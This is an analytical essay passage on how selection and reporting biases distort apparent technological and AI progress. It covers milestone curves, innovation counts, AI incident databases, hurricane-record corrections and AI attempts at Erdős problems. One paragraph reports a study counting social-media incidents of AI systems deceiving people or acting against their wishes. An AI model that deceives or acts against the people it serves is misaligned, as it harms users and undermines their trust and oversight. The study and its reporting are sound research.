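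R² doesn't help much in choosing between these explanations, because it is easy to get a high value when the data cover such a wide range. The rates in Modis's list span about eight powers of ten, so even if the points were typically off by a factor of two, a fit on logarithmic scales would still have an R² of about 0.98. On ordinary scales, where a few very old events dominate, a straight line through the gaps and ages had an R² of only 0.7, according to the 2006 blog post.

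The date of the singularity is less certain than the shape of the curve. Moving it by 30 years makes no visible difference to the fit for milestones as old as the dinosaurs, so the 2029 estimate depends on the last few milestones. Modis dates his milestones for modern physics and the transistor to 1900 and 1950. Putting that 50-year gap into Korotayev's formula gives a singularity in 2003. The next gap, from 1950 to the Internet in 1995, gives 2042. Panov had obtained 2004 by using a different method on his own list.

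### A turning point instead of a singularity

Korotayev's equation implies that by the end of 2026 a milestone comparable to the industrial revolution should arrive about once a year, but he didn't take this literally. He compared the equation with a similar curve for world population that Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in 1960, which reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth had stopped following that curve in the early 1970s and begun to slow. Korotayev argued that the pace of technological and social change was also near a turning point, after which it would slow over the long term, and he thought the slowdown had probably begun already.

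This conclusion comes mostly from the comparison with population. The milestones themselves fit an accelerating curve almost perfectly, so they show little sign of a slowdown.

Milestones may be more closely connected with population. *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006), by the blogger who later wrote about the special present, compared Modis's milestones with the number of people alive. Over the past two thousand years, the rate stayed at roughly two milestones per century for every billion people. If more people have more ideas, slower population growth should eventually mean slower growth in the number of milestones. The blogger thought that population might explain much of the historical acceleration, and that the habits of list-makers might explain the older part of the curve.

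Modis also rejected the singularity, even though Kurzweil's case for it relied on Modis's data. He accused Kurzweil and his followers of "some sort of pseudo-science" and argued that natural growth follows an S-curve, which rises steeply in the middle and levels off at a ceiling. Early on, an S-curve is hard to tell from exponential growth. By Modis's calculation, the two differ by only 15% when the S-curve has reached 13% of its final height. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that the same milestones could be the first half of an S-curve or the approach to a singularity.

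Exponential growth and an S-curve predict different dates for future milestones. In 2012, Modis calculated that if exponential growth had continued, the next milestones would have come in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and one would arrive every six days by 2022. His S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. When he revisited the forecasts after twenty years in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis noted that none of the milestones expected from exponential growth had appeared. This is evidence against exponential growth if Modis judges fairly what counts as a milestone.

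His own forecast has held up less well than this suggests. In his 2026 paper, he dates the AI milestone to 2023, ten years earlier than his S-curve had predicted. In 2012, he put the time of fastest change in the mid-1990s. He now puts it somewhere between the Internet and AI, and expects the next cluster of milestones around 2050. Both times, he placed the peak of all history within his own adult life. People who compile these lists can overrate the present whether they expect a slowdown or a singularity.

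The list also changed between the two fits. Modis had dated the first *Homo sapiens* to 555,000 years ago and the domestication of fire to 325,000. The 2026 paper's list has only 14 milestones and starts with fire, at 700,000 years ago, followed by *Homo sapiens* at 300,000. The curve still fits the first 13 with an R² of 0.98. If two of the earliest milestones can swap places without spoiling the fit, a close fit is weak evidence that the dates are right.

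### Huebner's decline

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre in California, was surprised by how slowly promised inventions were arriving. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he tested this impression with a much longer list. He counted 7,198 events between the fifteenth century and 2003 in *The History of Science and Technology*, a reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. He then divided the number of events each year by the world's population.

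A smooth curve fitted to the data peaked in 1873 and fell throughout the twentieth century, even though that century had more events than the nineteenth. Huebner concluded that technology was approaching an economic limit and had come about 85% of the way by 2004. He projected that the rate would fall below its highest level in the Dark Ages in 2024, though he warned against taking the exact years seriously.

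As a check, Huebner counted US patents per head of the US population and found a peak in 1916. Reason (2005) reported that this series had halved by 1985 but was back to 75% of its peak by 1999. John Smart of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a nonprofit that studies technological change, looked for newer figures when he reviewed Huebner's article. He found that patents per head had returned to 95% of their peak, according to a passage quoted in a MetaFilter discussion, *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005). A fall followed by an almost complete recovery isn't good evidence of an approaching limit. Patents are also a doubtful measure over such a long period because the law changed.

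Smart took the decline in the main count more seriously. Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Articles and Books* says his review discusses the reasons for an apparent decline that a few scholars had noticed independently. He suggested that people want fewer new inventions once technology has met their basic needs, and that innovation was becoming harder to see. In an article reproduced in Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), Smart gave the example of a modern car, which depends on a great deal of computation in its design, supply chain and manufacture. A historian might record the car as a single invention and miss the rest. This is a reasonable point about what lists leave out, but without a way to count the hidden innovations, it could explain away any decline.

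Another critic in the same article, as excerpted in *entering dark age of innovation nope* (2005), complained that Huebner had used "an arbitrary list of about 7000 events". The complaint applies at least as strongly to a list of 28. Huebner answered that a subjective list is still useful if its compilers apply the same standard throughout. His count has some support. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that a researcher named Woodley compared it in 2012 with a separate count by the political scientist Charles Murray and found a correlation of 0.865. Both counts could still be biased towards inventions that have had time to become famous.

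Huebner himself noticed that the standard for inclusion had slipped. The book has 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, most of which added little to the first. He argued, correctly, that removing such entries would make the recent decline steeper. But his method needs one standard throughout, and these entries show that Bunch and Hellemans didn't apply one.

Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, objected to dividing innovations by world population, arguing that the people who produce innovations were a shrinking share of it. If most population growth took place in countries with few laboratories, innovations per head would fall even if every inventor became more productive. Huebner had anticipated this objection, which was one of his reasons for also comparing American patents with the American population.

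### Why the lists disagree

Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, have since made a far larger count, using language models to search English Wikipedia for technological innovations and record when and where each first worked. They found 54,079 up to 1999 and stopped there because Wikipedia might not yet cover later ones properly. Over the long run, innovations per person rose enormously.

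| Record | What its authors counted | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis and Kurzweil | 27 or 28 merged milestones | Time to the next milestone | Acceleration up to 2000 |
| *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* | Modis's milestones over 2,000 years | Milestones per head | Roughly constant |
| Huebner | 7,198 events in one reference book | Events per head | Decline after 1873 |
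| Buera and colleagues | 54,079 innovations in Wikipedia | Innovations per head | Large long-run rise |

Part of the disagreement arises because some people count innovations and others count innovations per head. The world's population grew by a factor of 3.77 during the twentieth century, so if the number of innovations each year had tripled, the number per head would have fallen by about 20%. Both measures would be correct, but the total is more relevant to how fast the world is changing, while the number per head is more relevant to whether inventing is getting harder.

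The choice of country matters too. Buera and colleagues found that innovations per person had risen steadily in the United States for two centuries, had stagnated in Britain since the first industrial revolution, and had fallen in Germany and France after the Second World War. Someone who honestly compiled a list of British innovations could therefore report stagnation, while someone using American ones could report steady growth.

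This doesn't fully reconcile the counts, because American patents per head fell for most of the twentieth century while American innovations per head in Wikipedia kept rising. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from how much space each source had. Bunch and Hellemans had one volume to fill, so every page on the 1990s left less space for earlier centuries, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers can write as many articles about twentieth-century electronics as they like. Modis's logarithmic periods gave the last hundred years about as much space as several billion years of early life.

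Buera and colleagues checked their data against patents and found that countries with many innovations per head in Wikipedia also tended to have many patent applications per head. The comparison was limited to 1970 to 1999, so it can show that Wikipedia covers innovations from that period fairly evenly across countries, but not that its volunteers have covered the 1870s as thoroughly as the 1970s.

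Old reference books would allow a more direct test. A researcher could count the entries for the 1850s in histories of technology published in 1900, 1950 and 2000. If the number shrinks from one book to the next, later compilers have been dropping events as they recede into the past, and the researcher could estimate how much of the apparent acceleration comes from forgetting.

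## How does the choice of entries distort the apparent pace?

Before an event can appear in a chronicle, somebody has to make it public, and then a chronicler has to find it and decide to include it. A simple model multiplies these steps:

*entries = true events × chance that an event becomes public × chance that the chronicler includes a public event*

Suppose AI researchers produce 20 notable results every month. At first they publish 40% of them and a newsletter covers half of those, so it has 4 entries a month. A year later they publish 75% and the newsletter covers 80% of those, so it has 12. Each result's chance of appearing has risen from 20% to 60%, so readers see the monthly total triple even though researchers still produce 20 results a month.

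The choice of entries can also hide an increase in pace. Suppose researchers double their output from 20 results a month to 40 and publish everything, but the monthly newsletter always has ten items. Each result's chance of inclusion falls from a half to a quarter, and anyone counting entries sees no change.

Entries grow by the growth factor for events multiplied by the growth factor for the chance of recording them. If events double and the chance of recording them rises by half, entries triple. A newsletter that always covers one result in five gives far too low a total, but its entries grow by the same percentage as the events because the chance of recording them stays constant. If that chance changes over time, the record can imitate acceleration or hide it.

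Epidemiologists depend on this distinction because they never find every case of a disease. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* notes that constant under-reporting "does not affect the observed exponential trend". Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices*, checked this by simulating epidemics in a population of one million. Their growth estimates were unbiased when testing found a constant fraction of cases, too high when the fraction rose steadily and too low when it fell. They suggested watching the percentage of tests that come back positive, because a shift can indicate that detection has changed. A chronicler could similarly publish how many items he read each month as well as how many he kept.

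Better coverage can increase the number of entries only up to a limit, because the chance of recording an event can't exceed 1. If that chance started at 0.2, better coverage could multiply the entries by five at most. A twentyfold rise in entries would then require at least a fourfold rise in events, unless the chronicler had counted some events more than once.

Real records involve more than two steps. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six for a harm caused by AI. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and report it. A database's editors then have to find the report and decide that it fits their definition. If 80% of cases get through each step, about 26% reach the database. If 90% do, about 53% reach it, so the count would roughly double with no change in the number of harms.

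### Biases that tend to exaggerate progress

People announce AI successes more readily than failures, as Terence Tao has pointed out about mathematics. This reporting bias makes AI look more reliable than it is. It can also exaggerate the pace of progress, because if companies attempt ten times as many problems with the same success rate, the public sees ten times as many successes.

Grace (2020), writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched 37 technological trends for sudden jumps. She found ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress at the previous rate, including the Pyramid of Djoser and the first nuclear weapons. She also listed cases where she found no clear jump. One was AlexNet, an image-recognition system that many histories of AI treat as a turning point but that was only a few years ahead of the trend. A list of only the ten large jumps would suggest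 that technology often jumps ahead.

AI timelines can favour recent events, as lists of historic milestones do. Only 25 of the 529 entries in Globaïa's timeline date from before 1855. Most of that imbalance is real, because the technology for electronic computers didn't exist in 1800. Compilers who are short of early material may also lower their standard for it, which counteracts the usual bias towards the present. Globaïa's compilers may have done so, since their timeline includes Nathaniel Hawthorne's 1844 story about a mechanical butterfly but can't include every modern story about a robot.

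The number of people looking for entries also changes. Stanford HAI took its rising incident counts from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, attributes part of the rise to greater media scrutiny. The counts also depend on volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that one prolific submitter would stop looking for more reports on an incident when new articles added nothing or when time ran out.

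One editor's curiosity can affect the totals. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) wrote that reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election led him to search local coverage and work backwards. At least 15 of the 148 entries that the database added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. He warned readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurred.

An increase in the number of AI researchers is different, because more researchers produce more real events. If twice as many people publish twice as many results, a chronicle should double in length, even though the number of results per person hasn't changed.

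A single result can also get several entries. The Riemann proof could have one entry for its announcement, another for the computer check and a third for the shorter version. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an automated record of news about harm from AI, is particularly prone to duplication. Its software groups articles within a four-day window, so a follow-up a week later can be counted as a new incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases of self-harm involving chatbots, they found 77 matching entries for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left three individual cases. Duplicates always inflate the number of entries, and they also inflate its growth if journalists write more follow-ups each year. The limit on better coverage doesn't apply here, since one event can produce any number of entries.

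People get more attention for surprising or alarming claims. A sudden, dramatic case with an English-speaking victim is much more likely to reach an incident database than a credit-scoring system that quietly penalises people from certain postcodes. Similarly, AI Impacts (2015) argued that people who expect human-level AI within a decade have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in a century, and that publishers have more reason to print their forecasts. Comparing public statements with surveys, it estimated very roughly that the median public forecast was too early by less than a decade. Unless these incentives grow stronger over time, they distort the picture of AI more than its apparent rate of change.

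The way compilers record forecasts can add to the problem. Ray Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass as human in conversation, before 2030. Kapor bet that none would. AI Impacts used a data set that included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but not Kapor's.

The compiler's own beliefs and interests influence what looks important. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that optimists are more likely to enter the field. In its data, researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) were about two decades more optimistic than other AI researchers, and they made 13 of the 41 public predictions since 2000. AI Impacts admitted that expertise might explain the gap, and the optimists' predictions have held up better since then. A change in the compiler's beliefs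 distorts a chronicle more than steady enthusiasm, which produces a roughly constant bias, because a recent convert will start recording items that he would previously have ignored.

Finally, corrections get less attention than announcements. Crowds celebrated in the streets when the first transatlantic telegraph cable carried messages in 1858. It worked for about a month, and the next working cable came eight years later, as Grace recounts. A chronicle that recorded the 1858 cable but not its failure would date the lasting telegraph link between Europe and America eight years too early. If a steady share of entries turns out to be wrong, the record overstates the number of advances but not their growth rate. But if editors gradually remove the errors, the older years will be more thoroughly corrected than the latest months, and recent growth will look too fast.

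### Biases that hide acceleration

Chroniclers get used to progress, so a result that would have led a newsletter in 2023 might not get a line in 2026. This is threshold drift, and a rising threshold can hide acceleration completely. Suppose the typical AI result becomes twice as impressive each year, and a chronicler also demands twice as much before recording one. The number of entries stays the same while the advance behind each entry doubles each year.

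The same habit can affect records of harm. Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious uses such as scams had risen eightfold since 2022. The fall may mean that misinformation and discrimination became less common, or that journalists stopped treating them as news. Atherton worried about harms becoming "part of the background noise", which would lower the count even if the harms continued at the same rate.

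A reader can check whether the threshold for inclusion has changed by comparing the weakest entries from different years. If the least impressive item in a 2026 issue is a bigger advance than the least impressive one in a 2023 issue, the threshold has probably risen. The threshold can also fall, as it did for the space shuttle entries in Huebner's reference book.

Companies also keep some of their work secret. On 2 December 2026, the OECD monitor listed a warning from the US National Security Agency that AI advances reported by American labs had revealed weaknesses in current encryption. The labs had made the discovery earlier, but the entry gives only the date of the warning.

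How secrecy affects the apparent growth rate depends on whether companies change how long they wait to reveal their progress. If AI ability doubles every six months and companies always wait six months, the public sees half the true level but the correct growth rate. If the wait lengthens from six months to twelve over the course of a year, the public sees only six months' progress in that year. If the wait shortens, progress appears faster than it is, which could look like a sudden acceleration.

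Incident databases also add some entries long after the events. The entries that Atherton's team added in summer 2026 included a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021, and *Our World in Data's Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the totals for past years keep changing. A graph by incident date will therefore tend to show too few incidents for the latest months. If a typical month has half its eventual entries after three months, a month with 40 entries at that point will probably end up with about 80. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens (2026)* applies a more careful version of this correction, called nowcasting, but presents the results as patterns in reporting rather than true rates of harm.

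### When use, reporting and harm all grow

Incident databases have the opposite bias to lists of breakthroughs, because they leave out the uses of AI in which nothing went wrong. Someone who read only these databases might think that AI was getting steadily worse. Both kinds of record can grow quickly at the same time simply because more people are using AI.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore separate three things that a raw count combines: how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often that use causes harm. They tried this on conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

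| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Estimated share of these conversations that were harmful | 60% | 33% | 0.6 |

By the final measure, chatbots became considerably safer, although the entries suggest a sharp increase in harm. The total number of harmful conversations still rose because people had about three times as many conversations of the kind being measured.

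The estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's data. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, along with the company's own grading of ChatGPT's answers, and applied both to other companies' chatbots. After allowing for uncertainty, they put the probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen at only about 59%. Their method at least shows which figures would have to be wrong for that conclusion to fail.

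Researchers can sometimes adjust for attention but not for use. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for screenshots and shared conversations in which AI systems appeared to deceive people or act against their wishes. They started with about 3.4 million posts, used AI models to find 895 credible reports and merged these into 698 incidents. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, from 65 to 319.

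Posts discussing such behaviour increased only 1.7 times, so greater interest in the subject explains at most part of the rise. Dividing the larger increase by this one leaves an increase of about 2.9 times. Shaffer Shane and colleagues thought this might reflect changes in how AI systems behave, more use of AI agents, or more people posting good evidence. Without a count of the tasks people gave to agents, nobody can tell from these figures whether the agents behaved worse on each task.

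Measuring incidents as a share of AI news instead of counting them can reverse the trend. The OECD monitor's total grew from 14,530 entries when Mengesha and colleagues examined it to about 19,565 in early December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the monitor's monthly count reached 435 at the start of the year. Yet according to the monitor's front page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share can fall without any change in harm if journalists write more about AI products and stock prices.

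The total includes "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm. On 2 December these included Elon Musk warning about human extinction and the Greek prime minister talking to students about deepfakes. The total could therefore rise simply because politicians and executives are giving more warnings.

### Storms that no ship met

Climate scientists have had to correct a similar record of Atlantic hurricanes. Before satellites, a hurricane was recorded only if it reached land or a ship encountered it, and in the nineteenth century large parts of the ocean had few ships. In the uncorrected record, the annual number of hurricanes rose by about 1.4 per century between 1878 and 2008, a statistically significant increase.

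In *Estimating Annual Numbers of Atlantic Hurricanes Missing from the HURDAT Database*, Vecchi and Knutson used satellite-era hurricanes to estimate how many earlier observers had missed. They compared the path of each recent hurricane with the positions of ships in an earlier year to judge whether anyone would have detected it. They counted a hurricane as detected if its hurricane-force winds struck land, or if ships encountered the storm twice, including once at hurricane strength.

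They estimated that observers had missed about three hurricanes a year at the start of the record and about half a hurricane a year just before satellite observations began. The number missed rose temporarily during both world wars. Adding the missing storms turned the increase into a decrease of about one per century, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change. Hurricanes that struck the United States, which observers were much less likely to miss, also showed no significant trend.

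Better instruments also lowered the threshold for including a storm in the record. Earlier research found that storms lasting two days or less accounted for much of the apparent rise in tropical storms, probably because observers had become better at detecting them. When Vecchi and Knutson left out hurricanes that lasted a day or less, even the uncorrected record showed no significant upward trend.

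The correction depends on assumptions, including that ships didn't change course to avoid hurricanes. Its size is also open to dispute. *Mongabay's Historical records of Atlantic hurricanes are accurate says study (2007)* describes an estimate that observers missed an average of at most about one tropical storm a year back to 1870. Vecchi and other colleagues later extended the corrected hurricane record to 1851–2019, and PreventionWeb quotes him calling the older data "contaminated by historical undersampling".

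A researcher could apply the same method to an AI newsletter. She would take the entries from a recent month and estimate how many the newsletter would have included in 2023, using only the sources its editor read and the standards he applied then. If only half would have qualified, she could double the 2023 count before comparing the two years. She could also count the events that no competent chronicler would have missed in either year, the equivalent of hurricanes that reach land, and check whether they had increased at a similar rate.

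### Estimating what two lists both missed

When two people have recorded the same period separately, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many events both missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks.

Suppose one AI chronicle has 60 entries for a month, another has 50, and 30 events appear in both. The first chronicle includes 30 of the second's 50 entries, or 60%. If it also includes 60% of all events, its 60 entries imply a total of 100:

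*estimated events = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100*

Together the chronicles contain 80 different events, so they probably missed about 20. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a slightly adjusted formula that works better for small samples. With these numbers, it gives (61 × 51 / 31) − 1, or about 99, with a 95% range of roughly 84 to 115.

That study also sets out four conditions. Researchers must clearly define what belongs in the total and correctly match entries between lists. The lists must be independent, and every event must be equally likely to appear in each one. AI chronicles are likely to fail the last two conditions because their editors often read the same posts and some results are much more eye-catching than others.

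Copying makes the estimate too low. If there were 150 events, independent lists of 60 and 50 would share about 20, and the formula would correctly give 150. If both chroniclers read the same viral posts and the overlap rises to 30, the estimate drops to 100. The estimate is also too low when some events are more eye-catching than others, because both chroniclers will tend to record the famous ones. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the estimate is too high when appearing in one list makes a case less likely to appear in the other. This could happen if a newsletter avoided stories that its rival had already covered.

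Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, compare copying between lists to keeping a few fish in the net after the first catch and counting them again in the second. They studied lists of 192,551 people in England who used heroin or crack cocaine, compiled from drug treatment, arrests and probation. Officials sometimes referred people from one service to another, which created overlap that could not show how many users were missing from the lists. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly but gave totals ranging from 288,000 to 927,000, and only knowledge of how the services worked could help to choose between them.

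AI records are connected in similar ways. Mengesha and colleagues think the two main incident databases probably share many of their news sources. If copying is the main problem, a capture-recapture estimate still gives a useful minimum for the number of missed events. Two lists that share 30 entries even though they copy from each other have probably missed at least 20 events.

Repeating the calculation can help separate real growth from better coverage. If the two chronicles have 80 and 75 entries a year later and share 60, the formula again gives 80 × 75 / 60 = 100. Both lists have grown by at least a third, but the estimated number of events hasn't changed. That would be good evidence against a speed-up if the chroniclers worked as independently as before. If they had started copying each other more, the extra overlap would lower the estimate, which could then stay at 100 despite a real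 increase.

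## What changes when failed attempts are counted? The case of open mathematics problems

Comparing two chronicles can reveal successes that both missed, but it can't reveal failures, because hardly anyone announces them. A company that reports solving ten problems may have tried twelve or twelve thousand. Mathematics is a good field for finding out how much unreported failures matter, because it has both a public tally of AI's successes and tests in which researchers recorded every attempt.

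### Ten problems that somebody had already solved

The tally is Terence Tao's community page of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, which exists partly because of a mistaken claim. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Within days Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions that were already published. According to Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted his post.

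The mistake was easy to make because of how Bloom's site uses the word "open". *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains that an "open" problem there is roughly one for which at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find it. GPT-5 had found published solutions that those searches missed, which was useful to Bloom but wasn't new mathematics. The publicity drew many more AI users to the site, which prompted Tao to start his page.

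On his page, Tao warns that the problems vary in difficulty, that some "open" ones may have forgotten solutions, and that people seldom report failed attempts. The site listed 483 problems as solved in January 2026 and 565 in August, but a problem's status can change because an AI system solved it, because a person did, or because someone found an older paper that had already solved it.

Another public database records failed attempts as well as successes, and it put the success rate of AI tools at about 1 to 2%. Roughly 700 problems were open at the time, so even that rate would produce 7 to 14 solutions, enough for a newsletter to report new ones for months.

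### From 700 problems to two new solutions

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues gave all 700 problems then marked as open to Aletheia, a research agent Google DeepMind built on its Gemini model. Aletheia checked its own answers and flagged some as possibly correct. Mathematicians then graded those, first quickly and then with help from specialists.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
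| Problems attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that Aletheia thought might be correct | 212 | 30% |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new answers, found without human help | 5 | 0.7% |
| New answers that settled the whole problem | 2 | 0.3% |

Fifty technically correct answers were worthless because they relied on a slip in the wording or an unintended reading of a technical term. Of the 13 that answered the intended question, eight were already in the literature. Aletheia had located five of those solutions and rediscovered the other three. One of the rediscoveries was a variant of a problem from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the mathematical olympiad.

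The mathematicians found it harder to establish that an answer was new than that it was correct. At one stage they had nine apparently new solutions, but the number fell to five as they searched the literature and consulted outside experts. If they had announced each result as soon as they checked the proof, almost half the announcements would have wrongly claimed that the result was new. Their experts thought none of the five was worth a research paper by itself.

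Feng and colleagues also object to a common argument that AI is "accelerating science", which usually rests on cases where AI finished a task faster than a human would have. These comparisons leave out the hours that experts spend rejecting wrong answers, hunting for subtle errors and looking for earlier solutions. In this experiment, experts had to reject 137 flawed answers and 50 meaningless ones to find 13 good ones.

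The 0.3% is a minimum, though. Nobody graded the 488 answers that Aletheia had rejected, and some of them may have been right.

### Tao's four complaints, and a fifth

Tao discussed the weaknesses of announced results in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) summarises his four complaints and adds a fifth.

Tao's main complaint is reporting bias, which leaves the public with what Adamczewski and Bloom call "a numerator without a denominator". In May 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the company said it had evaluated the model on "a collection of Erdős problems". That phrase doesn't specify the number of problems, which could have been ten or six hundred.

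He also complains that companies often don't disclose costs. OpenAI did give a figure when it published solutions to ten more problems in August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the tokens (the units of text that models process and customers pay for) needed to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison read this as $2,000 for each problem. More importantly, Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how much it had spent on problems it failed to solve.

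Human help is another unknown. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI on problems from their own unpublished research. In its first round, in February 2026, OpenAI's model solved about five of ten problems. OpenAI disclosed in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that people had chosen some of the answers from several attempts. According to The Sociable, other AI systems that the organisers had tried themselves confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two proofs survived expert review.

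Tao's remaining complaint is contamination, meaning a model may have seen the solution, or much of it, during training. Contamination needn't involve a published paper. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, notes that after OpenAI's August release, researchers in the field said that key ideas might have come from their unpublished work.

Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically runs different AI models on the same open problems. This matters most for judging the pace of progress. Suppose a company solves a problem in August with a model that it hadn't tried on that problem before. A model from the previous winter might have solved it too, in which case the August date is little evidence of when AI became able to solve it.

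### What happens when researchers fix the list first

Google DeepMind ran a proof-search agent on every Erdős statement that volunteers had translated into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so the agent's failures can be counted along with its successes. It resolved nine of the 353 statements, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine belong to only seven problems, because some problems have several parts or variants. They count four of the seven as unambiguously settled.

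The success rate depends heavily on which problems are included. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) used 492 conjectures about number sequences, most of which had probably received little attention. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, or 30%, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random subset of 100, with a limit of $200 each, but scored 0% on the famous problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*. A company could therefore honestly report a success rate of 44% or 0% for the same model, depending on which problems it chose.

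First Proof's organisers took over the testing for their second round. They ran four AI systems on ten problems and sent the 39 resulting answers to thirty expert referees, who didn't know which system had written which. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. This was the systems' combined score, so it doesn't mean that any one of them solved seven. If each had a 26% chance on every problem and their successes were independent, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time:

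*1 − (1 − 0.26)⁴ ≈ 0.70*

Real successes aren't independent, because an easy problem is easy for everyone, so the typical system probably did better than 26%.

### Sixty-eight famous problems at $300 each

For *FrontierMath Erdős*, published in September 2026, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered among the most interesting and difficult still open on his site. A human who solved any of them could expect to publish in a high-level journal. Each AI system had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a complete Lean proof or disproof without human help.

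A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, resolved none. Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", which dates from 1931. It cost $405, however, so Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it in the score. (They had metered Astra at an older model's prices, which let it overspend.)

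Later attempts with Astra used larger budgets and different settings. Altogether, it resolved five of the 68 conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It resolved one in all six attempts and another in all four, but each of two others in only one of three, so a single attempt can easily fail on a problem that the model is able to solve. But 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures resolved none of them.

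A score of zero on 68 problems is also less conclusive than it looks. A model with a true success rate of 1% would have about an even chance of solving none of them (0.99⁶⁸ ≈ 0.5). At the usual 95% confidence level, zero out of 68 is compatible with a true rate as high as 4%, and two out of 68 with anything from about 0.4% to 10%.

The test also has a selection problem. Bloom could choose only from problems that were still open in August 2026, and by then AI had solved several of the famous ones, including the unit distance problem. Excluding solved problems leaves a list on which AI will tend to score badly. The Lean requirement lowers scores further, because a model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while rebuilding the standard results that the argument relies on. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability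 for this reason.

Even so, the controlled tests show clear improvement. In December 2025, Aletheia fully solved 0.3% of a list that included many obscure problems, and some of its new answers were at the level of graduate exercises. Nine months later, Astra solved 3% of a much harder list under a strict budget. The lists differ too much to calculate a rate of progress.

### Mathematicians who say they used AI

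Another kind of denominator is the total number of papers. For *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) collected all 32,944 mathematics papers submitted to the preprint site arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026. They had an AI model search each one for statements by its authors about using AI. They counted the use as substantive if AI had helped with the mathematics, for example by constructing a proof, but not if it had only tidied the English or written code.

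| 2026 | Papers | Disclosed substantive AI use | Disclosed help with language and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5,265 | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| April | 5,097 | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| May | 5,525 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| June | 6,106 | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| July | 6,464 | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| 1–20 August | 4,487 | 14.1% | 14.3% |

Substantive use rose tenfold, from 1.39% to 14.09%. There are enough measurements to test for acceleration, and disclosed use did accelerate. The share of papers disclosing it grew by 32% between May and June, by 75% between June and July, and by 94% between July and August. The increase came from many people, since 84% of the 2,764 authors appeared on only one of these papers.

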